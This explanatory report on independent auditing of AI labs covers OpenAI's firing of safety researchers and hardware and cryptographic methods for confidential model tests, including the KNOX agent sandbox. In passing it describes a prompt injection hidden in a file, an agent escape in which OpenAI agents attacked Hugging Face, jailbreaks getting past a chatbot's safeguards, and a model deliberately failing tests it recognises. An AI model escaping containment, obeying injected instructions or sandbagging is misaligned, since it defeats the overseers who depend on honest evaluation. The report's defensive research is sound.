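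Staffing differs as well. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects the team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have teams of examiners, rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Six people could still investigate a few questions well. But if they reported no problem in an area, readers would need to know whether they had examined it.

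METR can tell the public what it thinks of Anthropic, which gives it an advantage over a bank examiner, whose reports are confidential and normally unavailable to depositors. METR's influence comes from this publicity, while an examiner's comes from enforcement. Publicity works well if customers, investors or lawmakers care about the finding, but not if the finding is too technical to attract attention or the important part is redacted.

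A financial auditor is a closer match. A listed company chooses its auditor, but the law requires it to have one, so it can't respond to bad findings by going without an audit. Illinois will put large AI developers in roughly this position when its audit requirement begins in 2028.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk. On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, after investigating a suspected leak. The investigation began with a September article that said the design of the company's Astra model improves performance but makes the model's reasoning less visible to people, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

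OpenAI's security team asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to an outside safety researcher to disappear, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. The company fired all three a week later.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the researchers had made public. The company denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns and said it remained committed to embedding outside assessors. It has not published details of the alleged violations.

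The researchers deny the leak. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation. He says managers told him, only verbally, that the problem was how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote. He believes he was really fired for warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says the company told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. The researchers' letter, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says he took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

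Outsiders can't tell which account is right. The disappearing messages are weak evidence of a leak, because people who work with secrets have good reasons to use them, but their deletion also removed a record that might have cleared the researchers. Both sides could be describing the same conversations. A researcher might have thought a safety assessment needed an explanation of a model's design, while the security team saw that explanation as the loss of a trade secret.

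That overlap is likely to recur. If a new design hides a model's reasoning, an assessor needs to know, because methods that rely on reading the reasoning may stop working, but the design may also be the company's most valuable secret. Anthropic excludes architecture from what its staff may freely tell METR, although Clubic reports that the company generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. Anthropic's staff at least know that they need permission to discuss architecture, whereas Korbak says he never learned which of his conversations had been unacceptable.

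OpenAI's November terms make the limits clearer by listing which employees may speak to Apollo. They would be fairer to employees if they also specified who can clear a disputed fact for release, how quickly, and what happens to someone who makes an honest mistake. OpenAI says it is "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes, but an employee has to trust that managers will judge the mistake the same way. METR has proposed private interviews with staff, which would let them raise concerns without the company knowing who they were.

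Without that protection, clearer rules may simply make people less willing to speak. Wang fears that employees "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*. An engineer who took a warning to METR or Apollo might also have no protection under California's whistleblower rules for AI, because neither group is a regulator or the engineer's employer.

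## Hardware and cryptography that keep the model secret during a test

Outside testers at Anthropic and OpenAI promise not to reveal the companies' secrets. Computer scientists are also designing tests in which the tester never sees the secrets.

Suppose a security agency has 500 secret questions about attacking power stations and wants to know how many of them an unreleased model from Halden, the invented developer, can answer. Halden won't hand over the weights, because anyone who copied them would have its product. The agency won't hand over the questions, because they describe weak points in real power stations and Halden could train its model on them. A regulator who sees neither wants proof that this model got the reported score, because Halden could otherwise invent a number or test a weaker model.

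### A test inside a sealed part of a computer

A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe how to run a confidential test in one. For Halden and the agency, it would work like this:

1. The agency and the regulator agree on the questions and on a test program whose only output is the number of correct answers.
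2. A computer starts the protected area from published software, which creates two keys. Anyone can use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key, which stays inside, can unlock it.
3. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs that measurement, together with the public key, using a secret from the manufacturer. This signed statement is an attestation.
4. Halden and the agency check the signature and compare the measurement with the published software. If someone had altered the software to copy the weights, the measurement would differ and they would stop.
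5. Halden encrypts its weights, and the agency encrypts its questions and test program. Each sends the files along with a key that only the protected area can unlock.
6. The protected area decrypts everything and runs the test in a sealed compartment.
7. Only the score leaves. The chip signs a statement linking the score to a hash of the model and a hash of the test, and the statement goes into a public log.

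A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file. If Halden changed a single weight, the hash would change too, so the regulator can tell which model got the score without seeing the weights. The score reveals very little about the model, because a number from 0 to 500 carries at most nine bits of information, while a model's weights take up billions.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud and ran 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. The prototype processed 1.84 tokens (words or pieces of words) per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip (GPU), and cost about 48 times as much per token. Most of the extra cost came from general-purpose processors, and the protected area roughly doubled the cost. GPUs with built-in protection should do much better. The prototype also needed a compressed copy of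 the model, which answered 51.4% of general-knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU.

Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2023 project in which OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops privacy software, used trusted execution environments for AI evaluations, but they criticise it as too specialised and hard to reproduce. Developers also have their own reasons to want this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* announces joint research on using it to protect the company's weights and its users' data.

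### KNOX, a sandbox for AI agents

A score is less informative about an AI agent, which can send emails or run programs, because a regulator also needs to know what the agent did. Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026), in *KNOX*, present what they call the first regulatory sandbox built on trusted execution environments. They derive four requirements from the EU's AI Act:

- **Compliance:** the agent follows the applicable laws and doesn't stray from its task.
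- **Confidentiality:** regulators never see the weights, in keeping with the Act's protection of trade secrets.
- **Attestability:** the sandbox produces tamper-resistant evidence for the exit report, which authorities in several countries can check.
- **Scalability:** the sandbox can handle several tasks and several agents at once.

The paper describes sandbox testing as compulsory for companies, but the Act only requires countries to offer it.

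Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a sales report and email the summary to an auditor. In KNOX, a model called the planner reads the request before the agent opens any outside file. It lists the expected steps in order, with the auditor's address. It also lists the operations the computer may perform, the privacy laws that apply and the conditions for stopping.

A second model, the executor, then does the work, and a monitor checks each step it proposes against the list. The sales report might contain a hidden instruction to email everything to a stranger, an attack known as prompt injection. If the executor follows that instruction, the address won't match the list and the monitor will block the email.

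Privacy law requires more judgement, so KNOX uses another language model as a judge. The judge's decision depends on who is sending what information to whom, whom it is about and why it is being sent. For example, the judge might allow a hospital's agent to send a patient's test results to an insurer for payment, but not to a marketing company.

KNOX records every permitted and blocked action in a chain. The hash of each entry depends on the entry before it, so deleting, changing or reordering anything alters the final hash, which the chip signs. Regulators in Spain and Germany could then check the same record without contacting each other or seeing the weights.

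Everyone has to trust Intel and NVIDIA, which make the chips, though not the server's operating system. Regulators also have to trust the planner and the judge. Duddu and colleagues assume that the models come from trusted public sources and that an attacker can tamper only with outside material such as web pages. These assumptions exclude a developer who supplies a planner designed to write permissive lists. The record would show which planner ran, but not whether it was designed to do this.

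The experiments used three open-weight executors with 8 to 14 billion parameters and simulated versions of 40 applications, such as Gmail and GitHub. The privacy law check had 150 test cases, and each of the other checks had 400.

| What KNOX checked | Violations blocked | Legitimate actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Steps in the plan | 100% | 100% |
| Operations on the computer | 100% | 100% |
| Conditions for stopping | 100% | 100% |
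| Privacy law | 82% to 100%, depending on the executor | 90% to 96% |

The perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the monitor compares actions with an exact list, and the experiment counted any unplanned step as a violation. An agent that found a website down and sensibly tried another would also be blocked. Duddu and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how often an agent strays, and they suggest that regulators set a maximum share of blocked actions. But that share would include both successful attacks and harmless improvisation, so a regulator would also have to read the blocked actions to tell them apart.

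The privacy results are a better guide to real use because the judge had to interpret the law. With one executor, Gemma-3-12B, the judge missed 18% of the forbidden disclosures.

Building and signing the record added less than 1% to the running time. That figure excludes the overhead of the trusted execution environment, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks, and the time the judge takes to decide. Even so, KNOX is far more practical than the slow Amazon prototype.

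Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could help prevent escapes like the one in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, by blocking network access and letting regulators confirm the block. The current version can't fully confirm it. The signed evidence shows that the plan ruled out network access, but it doesn't directly prove that the computer switched on the filters that enforce the rule. Anthropic's misconfigured test environments had a gap of this kind. Duddu and colleagues propose having the chip measure the filters too, but leave this for future work.

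### Proving a score with mathematics

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used in it. Halden would first publish a commitment, a fingerprint that ties it to one set of weights. Software would then turn the model's calculations into a huge set of equations, and Halden would prove that it has numbers that satisfy them all and match the commitment.

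The regulator can check this proof without repeating the calculation, because random checks make cheating almost impossible. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so comparing them at a point picked at random from trillions will almost certainly show that they differ. A method called sumcheck applies a similar idea to the long sums inside a neural network. It checks a sum of 2^n terms in n short rounds, so about a billion terms take 30 rounds (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026, *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*).

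In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues applied such proofs to test results. The developer proves that each answer came from the model with the published hash. It can then publish all the proofs, which exposes the individual answers, or combine them into a single proof of the score. The method worked, but it took 46 minutes to prove one step of a language model with only 250,000 parameters.

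Proving has since become much faster. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes two of the newest systems, Solberg's own and Anthropic's FlashProve. The table compares them with ezkl, the software South and colleagues used, and with zkLLM, whose results Xia and colleagues summarise.

| System | Model size (parameters) | Reported proving time | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ezkl, 2024 | 250,000 | 46 minutes for one token | Yes |
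| zkLLM, 2024 | 13 billion | 13 minutes for 2,048 tokens | Yes |
| Sable, 2026 | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | No |
| FlashProve, 2026 | 401 billion, of which each token uses 16 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches | Yes |

These systems ran on different hardware and proved slightly different things, so the times aren't directly comparable. Sable's proofs take 41 to 50 times as long as running the model, but at public GPU prices a 4,096-token request costs 6.4 cents to prove. A regulator could check such a proof in 19 seconds on one processor core. However, each proof leaks a little information, and about 19,000 of them would reveal the weights. Solberg therefore recommends Sable for open-weight models.

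FlashProve is closer to what Halden needs. By default it proves only the next token after a passage of text, which is enough for a multiple-choice answer. If each of the agency's 500 questions filled 1,024 tokens, one GPU could prove all the answers in about 77 minutes. Long written answers would take far longer because each token would need its own proof. FlashProve can also check whole replies, but by a looser standard. Anthropic demonstrated it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights are public.

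*zkLLMPoT* (2026) presents another system, designed for audits, which proves that a fixed model reaches a claimed result on text chosen by the auditor. Producing a proof for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters took 41 to 59 seconds, and checking it took less than half a second. The measurements used artificial data. They covered only one 512-token passage, so a full test would take much longer.

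Spot checks take even less computation. The method in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) examines a sample of the calculation and prepares the evidence in milliseconds, whereas zkLLM needed 388 seconds on a 7-billion-parameter model. But the spot-check evidence includes some of the weights, so a developer who wants to keep its model secret would have less reason to accept it.

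None of these proofs would keep the agency's questions secret from Halden, because Halden has to run the model on them itself. If the agency sent the questions only after Halden had committed to its weights, Halden couldn't adapt that model to the test, but it could train its next one on the questions. A trusted execution environment therefore suits secret questions better. A zero-knowledge proof is the better choice if the questions are public and the regulator doesn't trust the chip makers.

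These proofs also change the model slightly, because they work with whole numbers while AI models normally use decimals. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B picks the same next token as the usual version in 86.3% of cases. Test scores can change much less. For two other models, Solberg found differences of at most 1.7 percentage points on two standard benchmarks. But the proof strictly applies only to the whole-number version, so a developer that wants the proven score to apply to its product would have to sell that version.

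### From test results to an exit report

A regulator needs more than a signed score to write an exit report. *The AI Assessment Sandbox Configurator* (Buscemi, Castignani and colleagues, 2026) presents open-source software that organises the testing and the evidence. A firm can run the software on its own computers so that sensitive data never leave them, but the software doesn't hide the model from its testers.

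The Configurator is software for sandboxes that include technical tests. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes*, a companion paper by Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues (2025), distinguishes firms that want testing from those that want only legal guidance. A firm that wants testing first fills in a questionnaire. A language model turns the answers into a standard profile, which the firm can correct, and a technical tester uses the profile to choose tests from a catalogue. The Configurator then converts the results into a common format, shows different views of them to engineers, lawyers and officials, and produces a report. It also keeps a log designed to expose any later change to the results.

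The Configurator has had one trial in a real sandbox project, run by the EU-funded consortium EUSAIR. An Italian start-up brought a chatbot that helps companies write data-protection assessments in English, French and Italian. Testers ran a public test called StrongReject and found that some attacks could get past the chatbot's safeguards. The start-up added protections, and the chatbot did better on a second run. EUSAIR attached the Configurator's report to its official exit report.

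The trial shows that the software can produce a report a sandbox will use, and that the start-up improved its product before launch. Buscemi and colleagues give no scores, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Repeating the same public test also can't show whether the new protections stop other attacks. The testers ran both tests outside the Configurator and imported the results, and the trial produced no audit log, so the protection against tampering remains untested in a sandbox.

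The firm may also influence which tests the tester chooses, and it could look good by leaving out one it expects to fail. The Configurator's report lists the chosen tests so that the authority can see what is missing. The authority can also require a minimum set of tests.

### Which problems have a remedy

Hashes largely solve the problem of a developer testing one model and releasing another. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, the released model also runs in a trusted execution environment, which loads weights only if they match the tested ones. South and colleagues suggest a less demanding option, in which customers pick answers and demand proof that the tested model produced them. If Halden secretly used a weaker model for 5% of its answers, checking 100 random answers would have a 99.4% chance of catching it (1 − 0.95^100).

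Any change to the weights, even a harmless update, gives the model a new hash and breaks the link to the old score. The hash also doesn't cover safeguards outside the weights, such as a filter that blocks dangerous requests. This matters for CAISI and AISI, which often test versions with fewer safeguards than the public release has. If a developer removes safeguards by retraining the model, the tested and released versions will have different hashes.

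Schnabl and colleagues handle a similar problem with compressed models. They compress the model inside a trusted execution environment, which signs a statement linking the compressed version to the original. The same method could link versions with and without safeguards. It would prove how the developer made one version from the other, but not that the two behave alike.

Hardware flaws have only partial remedies. Duddu and colleagues cite three recent attacks, TEE.fail, Battering RAM and WireTap, which use a device placed between the processor and its memory. KNOX doesn't protect against attackers with physical access, and its security depends on manufacturers finding a defence. Whoever hosts the machine in a government test has that access, so either Halden could steal the questions or the agency could steal the weights, depending on which of them is the host.

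Running the test at a guarded site run by a neutral organisation would reduce this risk. Using chips from several manufacturers would make a false result easier to spot, but Schnabl and colleagues note that one compromised chip could then leak the secrets. Software flaws are easier to handle, because an attestation identifies the software and the parties can reject a version with a known flaw.

Secure hardware and cryptographic proofs can't fix a bad test. South and colleagues acknowledge that a verified result is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". If the agency's questions are too easy, or the model recognises the test and deliberately fails, the signature will still be valid. The regulator can reduce the first risk by having experts review the questions beforehand. Encryption doesn't help detect a model that hides its abilities, and how to do so is an open research problem.

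A score also doesn't show how the model reached its answers. If Halden's model answers 310 of the 500 questions correctly, the agency won't know whether the model could plan a real attack or has only memorised facts from textbooks. The two sides could agree to release some of the answers, but each one would reveal more about the model and the questions. After a worrying score, the agency would probably still have to send people to examine the model, and Halden would have to trust them to keep its secrets.
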